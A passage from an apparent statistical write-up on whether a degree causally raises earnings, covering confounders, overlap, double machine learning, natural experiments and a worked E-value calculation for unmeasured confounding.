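| What to adjust for | Age, gender and other traits that precede schooling, but not occupation or hours; fails because ability and family background are missing |
| Overlap | Probably passes for broad groups by age and gender |
| Estimate | The tree gives none, and double machine learning on this file could not remove bias from the missing confounders |
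| Unmeasured confounders | E-value of about 5.4 before any adjustment; no obvious negative control in the file |
| Experiment or natural experiment | School-leaving laws and twins suggest that schooling raises earnings on average, but mostly measure an extra year, not a degree |

The E-value is based on the whole file, in which roughly 48% of graduates and 16% of other people have high incomes, a risk ratio of 3. (An analyst starting from an odds ratio would first have to convert it to a risk ratio. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio when at least 15% of people have the outcome.) Confounders would need very strong links to both schooling and income to produce the whole difference, but risk ratios of 3.4 with each would be enough to halve the ratio to 1.5. Age and gender, which the file records, could account for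 part of the difference, apart from any effect of ability or family background.
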